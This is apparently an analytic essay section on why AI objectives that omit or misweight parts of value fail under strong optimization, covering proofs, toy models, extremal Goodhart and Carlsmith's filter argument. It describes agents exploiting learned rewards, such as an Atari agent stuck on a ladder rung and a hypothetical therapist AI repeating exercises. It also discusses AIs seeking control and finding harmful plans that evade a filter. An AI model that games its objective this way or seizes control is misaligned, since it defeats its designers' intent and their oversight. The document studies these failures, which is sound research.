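*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to omitted components under strong optimization. In its model, a human cares about several components of value, or attributes, and a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. The human's value function is continuous and increases with every component. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with each component it includes. A state is feasible only if a constraint function C is at or below zero. C also increases with every component, so more of anything uses up shared capacity. Each component has a minimum level. The robot starts from the present state and moves gradually through feasible states, and in the long run its proxy score approaches the highest attainable.

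If the robot settles in some final state, every omitted component must be at its floor there. The proof supposes the opposite:

1. Some omitted component is above its floor in the final state.
2. The robot can lower it slightly. The proxy score stays the same, and some capacity becomes free.
3. The robot can use that capacity to raise a component that the proxy mentions, so the proxy score goes up.
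4. The final state therefore did not have the highest proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had settled there.

The robot takes resources from the omitted components because it has another use for them, not because its objective counts those components as bad. It does this however small the component is. Under these assumptions, the 1% residue in the table lasts only if the floor protects it.

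The proof does not use the assumption that value rises with the features in the proxy, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a proxy that contains nothing of value. Suppose only x matters, but designers use y because the two are usually correlated. Optimizing y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that justified using y disappears.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that all components compete for the same capacity. If beauty makes people more productive or happier, an AI that counts only happiness has a reason to keep some beauty. Step 2 then fails because lowering beauty has a downside for the AI. How much beauty it keeps depends on how useful beauty is to it. This protection weakens if the AI finds a more efficient way to produce happiness.

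Present-day agents show a milder contrast between badly stated and unstated requirements. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks for AI agents, compared tasks with an ambiguous constraint and tasks where the constraint was missing. When the constraint was missing, the completion rate was 5.2 percentage points higher, but compliance was 41.9 points lower, and every completed run violated the constraint. This is weak evidence about strong optimization because the agents may have had no way to guess the constraint, but it suggests that agents seldom supply a missing requirement themselves.

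### How bad the final state is

Driving the omitted components to their floors is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the result as unsurprising and note that the final state might even be optimal. Their main theorem adds a condition under which it is bad. For every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). This definition ignores the floors. Under this condition, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The theorem shows that the condition holds exactly when, for any proxy that omits something and any level u, a low enough floor on an omitted component guarantees that value ends up at u or below.

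Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows why the condition has this effect. An optimizer that counts only happiness stops at a total value of 4.25, out of a possible 6.64, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would push it there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and total value would drop from 4.25 to −5.68. The optimizer never has a reason to stop, even though each further reduction in beauty frees less capacity than the one before.

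Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness. Value and the constraint function must each be a sum of separate terms, one per component. The value that a component adds per unit of capacity must never rise as the component grows, and must tend to zero. Raising a component must always use capacity at some minimum rate. Diminishing returns, which kept the loss from errors in the weights small in the previous section, make the loss from omissions large here, because an optimizer that keeps moving capacity into the same few components gains less and less true value while the losses from the omitted components continue.

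Without diminishing returns, the same neglect can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit taken from x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so value and the proxy reach their maximum together, however low the floor on x is. If the proxy were x instead, each unit moved from y to x would lose a unit of value. When compactness fails, some proxies are safe but others may still be disastrous.

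Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that recommends content online. Value to the designer is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four components can add up to at most 100. The system's proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In their simulation, value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually drops below its starting point whichever two components the proxy contains.

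The best state has 5 of each component, for a total of 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the achievable value. The loss stops there because a component's square rises again once the component falls below zero, so making diversity negative would use up capacity instead of freeing it. The example therefore shows that leaving out half of the components can make things worse than they were, but it doesn't show the unlimited losses that the theorem allows.

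An objective that includes every component of value can still lead an AI to neglect one of them entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to trade-off proxies with any rates of exchange between the components. It proves that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, some trade-off proxy brings value down to a given level exactly when some point on the Pareto boundary has that value or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Every point on the boundary is optimal for some objective of this kind, including the point where the AI gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

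In Neth's example, an objective that gives beauty less than a twentieth of the total weight leaves beauty at zero, as if the designers had forgotten it. This is a large error when true value weights the two components equally. Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but they do not show that training is likely to produce them. They also found that a trade-off proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has a shape they describe as possible but not very natural.

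### Neth's two conditions

Neth objects that compactness is both too strong and too weak to explain why proxies fail. It is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than −100, then every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least −100, and that set is unbounded because one can always lower some component further. Yet proxies can fail even when value has a lower limit. Neth replaces the sum x + y in his example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps value between 0 and 1 but ranks all states the same way. Compactness now fails, but the optimizer still drives beauty to zero and makes things worse if it started from 3 units of each.

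However, the losses differ greatly. If the state with neither good represents extinction, the squeezed function retains 97% of the achievable value, while the plain sum retains 64%. Neth is right that the direction of the change does not depend on compactness, but the size of the loss depends on the scale, which his squeezing changed.

Compactness is also too weak, because it shows harm only if the floors are low enough. In the original example it holds, but an optimizer that starts from 2 units of each good improves the total slightly, since the floor at zero stops it from going any further. Neth proposes two other conditions:

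- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where value is highest, at least one omitted component is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted component is above its floor today, and every feasible state where that component is at its floor is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's final state cannot be the best one, because every omitted component is at its minimum there. Neth defends the condition by comparing the components to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A good settlement would give something to at least some of those who were absent. If Actual Balance holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it is now. Neth defends this condition by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, perhaps for good reasons. Neither condition needs a full numerical scale of value. Minimal Balance requires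 only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete.

With a constant-elasticity value function and floors at zero, Minimal Balance holds at every r below 1, because the best plan then gives every component something. Actual Balance is a much stronger condition. With ten components and r = 0.5, the best world without one of them retains 90% of the achievable value, so Actual Balance holds only if today's world already has more than that. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 39%. Actual Balance holds for every world with some value only when r is zero or negative.

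A powerful AI would probably also increase the total stock of resources. If it can multiply them by a hundred and value is linear in resources, today's world has at most 1% of the achievable value, and leaving out one component at r = 0.5 would still make the world about ninety times better than the best that today's resources allow. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible whenever an omitted component contributes significantly to value. That is reasonable for one of his examples, a university department with fixed staff and hours. For an AI that expands what is possible, Actual Balance is plausible only if the omitted component is essential to value.

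Neth also uses the loss against the best achievable state to decide when a proxy is worth having. Finding and measuring true value takes resources, and doing so makes sense only if the value lost this way is no greater than the loss from using the proxy. In his example, the proxy loses about 2.4 units, so an institution that started with 3 units of each good should accept a loss of up to 2.4 units to include beauty, even though using the proxy would leave it only 1.75 units worse off than it is now.

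### Changing the proxy along the way

Omissions do less harm if designers can correct them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every omitted component at its present level while it improves the others, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in value. In the example of happiness and beauty, an AI that starts with 2 units of each and leaves beauty alone can raise happiness to 4. The total of 6 is 90% of the best achievable, compared with 64% if the AI lets beauty fall to zero. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make an AI avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

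The human could also watch and replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't protect against a robot that makes the worst possible moves, since it could destroy any amount of an omitted component for a tiny gain in the proxy. Switching such a robot off at once is the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes what it takes from an omitted component. They define the sensitivity of a component as the value gained per unit of capacity spent on it. If the proxy contains the components that are currently most sensitive, small efficient improvements in the proxy also improve value. The human must update the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much, and the robot must not obstruct the update.

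Combining both ideas leads to the best state if value is concave, the constraint is convex and compactness holds. At every step, the human gives the robot a proxy containing only the two components to which value is most and least sensitive, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In the recommendation example, value is always most sensitive to the scarcest component. Suppose the system starts with 9 units of revenue, 3 each of engagement and diversity, and 1 of well-being, a total of 16.

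| Step | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Even out revenue and well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Even out revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 19.4 |
| Even out well-being and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No proxy in this sequence mentions more than two of the four components, yet the system ends at the optimum.

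Neth objects that anyone who could carry out this procedure would hardly need a proxy. The human must measure every component, because each may enter the proxy at some point, and must know how sensitive each one is, which requires measuring true value. People usually turn to proxies because they can't do either. The robot must also hold constant the components that nobody is measuring. The proof also relies on compactness, which Neth rejects for the reasons above. He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure, even if people only stop the optimizer when things seem to be getting worse.

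Suppose nobody can measure well-being in the recommendation example. If the human evens out the other three components and the system leaves well-being at 1, the total reaches 18.2, or 91% of the best. If the system takes that last unit of well-being, the total is 17.3, or 87%, so protecting it gains little. But if value is the geometric mean of the four components, keeping well-being at 1 retains 74% of the best value, and letting it fall to zero retains none. Protecting the unmeasured component is the hardest requirement to meet, and it matters most when losing that component destroys all value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that it is an open question whether people could easily avoid such cases.

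### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that the value of the future may well be a product of fairly independent factors. If so, a future of happy and free clones, or of happy drones engineered in great variety, could fall far short of the ideal. In their toy model, each factor is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and value is the product. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible in this model, is worth 0.48.

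Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that best case, which requires a product of at least 0.24. If the best feasible future is instead set at the 99.99th percentile, the paper's usual standard, it is worth 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures reach half of that. Adding factors also makes it rarer for a future to reach half of the best case. With ten factors, the future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.05, and 0.4% of futures reach half of that.

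These results depend heavily on the assumptions of independence and multiplication. The following table changes one at a time, keeping five factors and the 99.9th percentile:

| How value depends on the factors | Average future | Best feasible future | Share of futures that reach half of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Product, all factors equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
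| Geometric mean, independent factors | 0.40 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Plain average, independent factors | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

If all five factors rise and fall together, the average future is more than five times as good as before, even though no factor is better on average. Some correlation seems likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill's list of possible moral errors includes settling on values without enough reflection, and a civilization that reflects well would presumably also do better on the other questions they list, which are population size, the treatment of digital beings, the nature of well-being and the division of resources in space. But an AI that increases some factors by taking resources from the rest makes high scores on all of them together less common than if the factors were independent.

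Replacing the product with the geometric mean raises the share of good futures from 1.5% to 41%, even though both functions rank futures in the same order. So the rarity of great futures depends as much on the scale of the value function as on the assumption that every factor is essential. A future that scores one half on all five factors is worth 1/32 under the product, so a 4% chance of a perfect future and a 96% chance of extinction would be better. Many people who think that happiness, autonomy and diversity are all essential would reject that gamble.

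One defense of multiplying the factors defines their scores by gambles. Suppose that a future with any factor at zero is as bad as extinction, and that a score of 0.5 means that, with everything else perfect, this level of the factor is as good as an even chance of perfection or extinction. If people's attitude to such gambles on one factor does not depend on the levels of the others, value has to be the product of the scores. Lowering one factor from 1 to 0.5 then halves value whatever the others are, and lowering a second does so again. Someone who prefers the geometric mean can also accept this argument by giving a factor at half its maximum physical amount a score of 0.87, the fifth root of one half. The remaining dispute is about how likely low scores are. In their toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a score below 0.1 is as likely as one above 0.9, but they offer no evidence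 for this particular distribution.

Two analogies have been offered for the idea that moral value is a product of several factors. The first is individual wealth, which roughly follows the lopsided distribution that multiplying many causes together would generate. The wealthiest people have far more than those who did well on most of the causes but not all. The second is illness. A person whose life is going perfectly except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in well-being to the median person than to the most fortunate. The wealth example shows that quantities produced by multiplying factors are common, but not that moral value is one of them. The illness example is more relevant because it concerns something people value for its own sake, and it supports the claim that one serious flaw can make a life much worse. But few people would say that a life with chronic pain is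 worth nothing when everything else is going well, so the example fits a low score on one factor better than a score of zero.

The toy model also draws every factor at random, which suits a future that nobody steers but not one steered by an AI with a near-miss objective. Suppose such an AI gets four of the five factors exactly right and has no influence on the fifth, so the future's value equals the fifth factor's score. If that score is still random, the average future is worth 0.5, and 76% of futures are worth at least 0.24, compared with only 1.5% when all five factors are random. If the fifth factor instead needs resources that the AI would use for the other four, and nothing protects it, its score falls to its floor, and the future is worth nothing if that floor is zero.

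## How strong optimization finds the places where an objective is wrong

So far the AI has made the same mistake everywhere, by giving a component the wrong weight or no weight. An objective can also be right about nearly every outcome and wrong about a scattered few. Suppose the outcomes an AI could bring about have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The objective has a 99% chance of scoring each outcome correctly, and otherwise gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The average error is only about 0.003. But about one outcome in a thousand has a false score above 0.9, and the AI prefers any such outcome to the best one.

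An AI that chooses among ten outcomes has about a 1% chance of finding a false score that high. With a thousand outcomes the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand finding one is nearly certain. The AI then picks what is effectively a random outcome in terms of true value. Such an outcome is worth 0.45 on average, so the AI gets about half of the achievable value. The objective is as accurate as before, but an AI that searches more outcomes is more likely to find an overestimated one, and it picks the outcome with the highest score.

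Underestimates do much less damage than overestimates. If the objective scores the best outcome too low, the AI picks the next best, which is worth almost as much. So an objective's average accuracy is a poor guide to what a maximizer will do. The AI is guaranteed to lose at most twice the largest gap between objective and value, but that guarantee doesn't help when even a single gap is large.

AI safety researchers call the general form of this failure extremal Goodhart. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

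1. The objective is similar enough to true value that the two go together within a limited range of outcomes.
2. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range.
3. In that larger range the correlation breaks down, so a top score is no evidence of high value.
4. The outcome should therefore be expected to have the average value of the larger range.

The amount of value lost depends on how rare valuable outcomes are. In the example above, the average outcome had half the value of the best one, so the AI kept half. If only one in a billion possible arrangements of matter is worth anything, the same argument implies that the AI keeps almost nothing. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and he says that anyone who relies on it needs to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down. If the correlation only weakens, the top-scoring outcome will still be better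 than a random one.

### When one wrong outcome is enough

Extremal Goodhart predicts an average outcome. Cross and colleagues ask when an objective that passes a strict test can lead to the worst outcome. In their model, an optimizer starts with a probability for each outcome and shifts the probabilities towards high scores. How far it shifts them depends on its optimizing power, k. It must meet four conditions:

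- With k at zero, the probabilities stay as they were.
- The expected score never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of ending up arbitrarily close to the highest score approaches 1.
- The expected score approaches the highest score.

The last two conditions are equivalent when scores are bounded, as they are in all of the paper's results. When scores are unbounded, an optimizer could meet the fourth condition but not the other by putting nearly all of its probability on worthless outcomes and raising its expected score through a tiny chance of an enormously valuable one.

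One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Another is a rule that picks a single top-scoring outcome whenever k is above zero.

The paper's illustration is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching. True value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The AI's objective agrees with these values except that it gives the crash a score of 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer produces these results:

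| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true value | Expected true value with a correct objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Cross and colleagues call an objective catastrophic only if every optimizer, from every set of starting probabilities, drives expected true value down to the value of the worst outcome as k grows. They also define a weaker version, in which expected true value ends at or below some chosen level.

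Even under this strict definition, a single wrong score can make an objective catastrophic. Suppose the number of outcomes is finite, values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and no outcome has a true value of 1. Then changing the worst outcome's score to 1 turns the true objective into a catastrophic one. Designers can exclude such objectives only by allowing no errors at all. At the junction, one error affects a quarter of all outcomes, but 20 switches have over a million settings, so an objective can be right about 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

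A catastrophe takes more errors if value is flat at the top. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect and the other 700 are not all equally good. If the objective's only error is to give the worst outcome a score of 1, that outcome ties with the 300 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities then ends up at the worst outcome once in 301 times and retains 99.7% of the achievable value. To be catastrophic, the objective must score all 300 perfect outcomes below the top and also overrate a worst outcome, because otherwise the AI would choose the best of the other 700. Cross and colleagues prove that the minimum is 301 errors.

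This protection can fail if the optimizer happens to break ties badly, since it can then still reach the worst outcome after one error. The protection also depends on the model's assumption that the objective has the same ceiling as true value. If the AI could give an outcome a score above that ceiling, such as 2, one error would again be catastrophic, however many perfect outcomes there were. A true value function that levels off therefore helps only if the AI's objective levels off at the same height.

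### Why a small tolerance removes the protection

The next model describes the world by n quantities, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. True value and the objective are continuous functions of these quantities, and each reaches both 0 and 1. The designers know that, for an outcome drawn at random from a test distribution, the objective differs from true value by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every value function, and for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic objective meets this standard.

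The proof in their appendix builds one:

1. Take the true value function and trim its extremes, so that all scores lie between λ and 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. No score changes by more than the tolerance.
2. At a worst outcome, add a peak that reaches 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a dip that reaches 0, so that the objective still covers the whole scale.
4. Narrow the peak and the dip until a random test lands in either with a probability of less than β.

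The tip of the peak is now the only outcome with the top score. Every optimizer ends up there as its power grows, and true value falls to zero.

The first step is to lower the score of every perfect outcome slightly, so that none has the top score. In the finite model, each of these changes counted as an error. Here the designers tolerate small differences, so the objective can still pass the test, even if 99% of the world is perfect. For example, suppose α is 0.02, β is 0.001, and the world consists of a single quantity that designers test uniformly. The objective can give all perfect outcomes a score of 0.99 and add a peak and a dip that are each 0.0004 wide. Only 0.08% of tests would land in the peak or the dip, but a maximizer would achieve nothing.

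Such a peak needn't be thin to escape testing when the world has many dimensions. With ten quantities, a ball whose radius is a quarter of each quantity's range fills only about 2.4 millionths of the space, so a hundred thousand random tests would probably all miss it. Testing the worst outcome directly doesn't help much. If there is only one worst outcome and the designers test it, the peak can't include that outcome, but it can be right beside it, where value is almost as low.

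These theorems show that catastrophic objectives exist among those that pass the test, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the objective in their proof as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. For instance, in the example at the start of this section, with a thousand outcomes, one randomly placed error is catastrophic in their sense only if it falls on the worst outcome and gives it a score above 0.9, which has a one in ten thousand chance of happening.

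Estimating the real probability requires knowing which objectives training favours. Evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, and an extra peak presumably makes an objective more complicated. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make any given objective as probable or improbable as one likes. The paper recommends limiting optimization instead of relying only on tests before deployment, and suggests using quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of actions.

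### Objectives that count everything

If the objective must increase with every component of value, it cannot peak at a terrible outcome. An outcome with more of everything always scores higher, so the AI ends up on the Pareto boundary, though it may be at any point there, as the previous section reported. For any chosen point on the boundary, the proof constructs a surface of equal score that touches the feasible outcomes only at that point. This is always possible because, on the boundary, more of one component means less of another.

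The restaurant example from that section gives one such objective. Let m be the number of meals and s customer satisfaction, each as a share of its maximum, and suppose the restaurant can reach any combination with m² + s² ≤ 1. The objective m + s²/4 rises with both, but its highest reachable value is at m = 1 and s = 0. Raising satisfaction slightly from zero adds less to the score than the lost meals take away, so the AI provides none. This outcome achieves 71% of the maximum possible true value if true value is m + s, and 0% if it is √(ms).

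Maximizing an objective that is linear in both m and s cannot reduce satisfaction to zero here. Under m + s/100, for example, the AI keeps 1% of the maximum satisfaction and achieves 14% of the best possible √(ms). The theorem covers any continuous increasing objective, including those that differ from true value in shape as well as in weights, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that small errors in the weights lose little value when the shape is right.

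### Treating means as ends

The errors in those proofs were chosen to produce a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an error that common training methods can produce, which is mistaking a means for an end. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook vegetables more often, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

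Their model gives each state a reward, which measures how good it is in itself. Each state also has what one might call its promise: the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that one can expect from that state onwards under the best plan. (Reinforcement learning calls this the state's value.) An objective conflates the two if, after rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × promise.

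The number β is the degree of conflation. The simplest example has three states: waiting, with a reward of 0; the means, with a reward of −1; and the goal, with a large reward, say 100. An AI that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance of succeeding at each step, say 1%. From the means it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to waiting. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns 0.97 per step on average. The worst is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

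The means has a low reward but a lot of promise, because the goal is one step away. With 2% conflation, the objective scores the means at 0.96 relative to waiting. An AI that keeps moving scores slightly more per step, so it still follows the best policy. With 3% conflation, the means scores 1.94, while moving on still scores only about 1 per step because a long wait follows each visit to the goal. The AI now stays at the means forever and does as badly as possible.

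Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation has this effect if the reward at the goal is large enough and success is rare enough. For 1% conflation, their proof requires a reward above 90,000 and a success rate below a third of a per cent. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they suggest that two features of the example matter more widely: some states have high rewards but can't be visited often, and others have a lot of promise and are easy to stay in, but have rewards well below average.

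The outcomes here are whole policies, and the error is large for some of them, even though it looks small beside the reward of 100. The best policy earns only 0.97 per step. With 3% conflation, staying at the means has a true average of −1 but a score of 1.94, a gap of almost 3. Rescaling the objective can't fix this. The AI loses 1.97 per step compared with the best policy, so by the inequality behind the guarantee, the objective's error on either the best policy or the one the AI chose must be at least 0.98 even after rescaling, which is more than the best policy earns.

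Marklund and colleagues also explain how the error could arise in training. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events, assuming that people judge only what happens in each sequence. If people also consider what each sequence will lead to, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, then with enough data the method learns promise instead of reward. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of the two. In the three-state example, learning promise leads to the worst policy whenever the reward at the goal is a little above 1 and success is rare. The proofs about peaks don't include a model of why training would produce the errors they describe.

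The paper cites some evidence from an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung, where the learned objective already gave it a reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a more practical case, an AI therapist for patients with compulsions. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure, but a therapist rewarded for such steps might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient leaves.

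Rewarding progress is not always harmful. Researchers have known since the 1990s how to do it without changing which policies are best, and they often do so to speed up learning. The therapist's provider would also notice the problem and correct it. Marklund and colleagues agree, but they expect the AI to find another intermediate step to repeat and would prefer a method that doesn't depend on catching each one.

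### Whether learned objectives are accurate enough

Yudkowsky's examples all involve one kind of error, leaving out a whole part of value, as Carlsmith notes with credit to Katja Grace. Grace objected in 2019 that people make this error when they write a description by hand. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from many pictures of faces makes different and milder mistakes, and most of its faces look like faces. She guessed that human values learned from examples would also be much closer to the real ones, so a future based on them might be wonderful, though not the best people could have imagined after thousands of years of careful thought.

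This is a good reason to expect high average accuracy, but a maximizer would look for the most face-like thing possible, which may not be a typical face. One way to test the difference is to search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network. When researchers did this without further restrictions, they got noise and fine repetitive patterns, which activated the network more strongly than any natural picture. In a later essay, discussed below, Carlsmith points out that an AI asked for the most cat-like image gives quite a reasonable answer. He leans towards the direct search as the better test, by analogy with people, who don't always know what would taste best to them, but he thinks the question is unclear.

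Much of the discussion of Grace's objection was about what learning can achieve. Some argued that today's image datasets are too poor to teach human concepts, but that an AI that could also touch things and see how they respond would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Skeptics replied that human values are harder to learn than trees, because nobody knows how to define them or how to check that an AI has the right concept. Grace and her supporters were trying to predict what will probably happen, while their critics wanted assurance in advance, as an engineer would for a bridge so much larger than any built before that the record of ordinary bridges is not enough. The theorems above support the critics in that random tests alone can't provide this assurance, but they have no bearing on the prediction.

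Grace's other doubt was about speed. If no AI takes over suddenly, people can keep correcting and replacing AI systems, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the errors take effect. The world already contains many agents with somewhat different goals, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. Several respondents made the related point that an AI designed to respect people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic, so people could correct its other mistakes.

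Fragility measures how much the outcome changes when the objective changes, so it depends on the process that turns objectives into outcomes as well as on value itself. The same flawed objective may be disastrous in a maximizer and harmless in a milder optimizer, or in a society that can overrule it. Even for a maximizer, the damage depends on which changes to the world are possible. Suppose that near the best outcome, value is 1 − 100x² − 0.01y², where x and y are two ways in which the world can differ from that outcome. An error that shifts the AI's choice by 0.1 along x loses all of the value, while the same shift along y loses 0.01%. If the AI can only change y, value is robust to errors of this size.

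### Differences between people

The extremal Goodhart argument sets no lower limit on the size of the differences it covers, so if small differences in values are ruinous under strong optimization, they should be ruinous between people too. This is the main point of Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*. He imagines classical utilitarians who, after reflection, adopt slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. If value falls rapidly with each small change, a universe full of one group's ideal pleasure would be almost worthless to the others. Some of his friends don't object to endless repetition of the best experience, or to bliss that is out of touch with reality, both of which Yudkowsky used as examples of futures without value.

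Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. Moral theories agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people adjusted their theories to fit those cases. The theories are like train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards different suburbs. Taken to extremes, one theory implies that we should fill the universe with pleasure, and another that we should sing praises forever. Classical and negative utilitarians have much in common, but given enough power, the first would aim for as much bliss as possible and the second for an empty universe.

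One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that people's selfish desires level off once they have enough, so their more impartial values decide what happens to the rest. He asks why an AI's desires couldn't be made to level off in the same way, if this helps. Without some such reply, the argument implies that no one can trust anyone else with the future, or perhaps even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

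Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. This is a judgment, but if it is right, strong optimization doesn't make every difference in values catastrophic, and the general argument is too strong. Differences between people's values would then provide limited evidence about which differences matter in AI systems. The evidence would be limited because no person has ever optimized a whole world, and an AI's values might differ from ours in ways that no two people's do.

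Carlsmith also argues that people rely on checks and balances and have never relied on having identical values, so nobody has to find out what a neighbour would do with unlimited power. On this view, much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent has full control. But he warns against taking too much comfort from a world of many competing AIs. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, a balance of power between them does little for people, who need some power of their own or allies who have it.

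### Objectives that rule options out

All of these arguments concern an AI that maximizes some long-term outcome. In an essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Carlsmith grants that such an AI would create a roughly worthless world unless its goals were exactly right or gave real weight to something that was. The essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, is a critique of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith argues that people should build AIs that follow instructions safely rather than AIs to be trusted with the whole future, which would have a reason to seize control even if their goals were perfect. He thinks building instruction-following AIs leaves more room for error.

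Carlsmith argues that some motivations work as filters. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available. Filtering is like recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph. This takes a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible, because it doesn't involve searching for extreme cases. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. This AI is safe as long as the two also match in the cases where a lie would give it power. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about odd hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy.

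A filter, then, only has to be accurate in the situations the AI will actually face, and Carlsmith thinks present-day machine learning gives some grounds for hope. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they are still useful on pictures unlike those in their training data. He also thinks the chatbots of the time followed instructions fairly well in new situations, and that more powerful systems would be very useful if they were equally reliable. An AI that could do irreversible harm would have to be much more reliable. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations in AIs smarter than people.

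The filter also doesn't eliminate optimization, since people will want some of these AIs to pursue long-term results. An AI that has to make money without breaking the law has a reason to find harmful actions that its concept of lawbreaking misses. Suppose that several harmful plans would each make more money than any harmless one, and that the filter independently misses each with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one gets through is about 5% with five such plans and about 63% with a hundred. If any get through, the AI will choose one of them. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour and considers it one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach. The other is how much weight to give the filter, since the AI will override the filter if the weight is too low and be too cautious to be useful if it is too high.

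Carlsmith therefore wants to limit both the harmful options available to an AI and its willingness to take them. In the example, cutting the number of tempting plans from a hundred to five helps about as much as making the filter twenty times more accurate. An AI with many easy ways to take control would probably find one that its filter lets through. Carlsmith says this applies even if the AI's idea of honesty is exactly the human one.

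## How the loss grows with optimization pressure

The errors in the last section were rare, and most of the scores were exactly right. Suppose instead that every outcome's score is slightly off:

score = true value + error.

Optimization pressure can be measured by the share of options that the AI accepts. An AI that accepts only the top billionth of scores applies far more pressure than one that accepts anything in the top 1%. Whether extra pressure helps depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

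### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose that true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Let c be the correlation between score and true value, and measure both in standard deviations above the average option. Then:

1. An option whose score is k above average has an expected true value of ck above average.
2. An AI with a perfect objective that selects equally hard finds an option whose true value is k above average.
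3. The imperfect objective therefore keeps a fraction c of the attainable gain, whatever k is.

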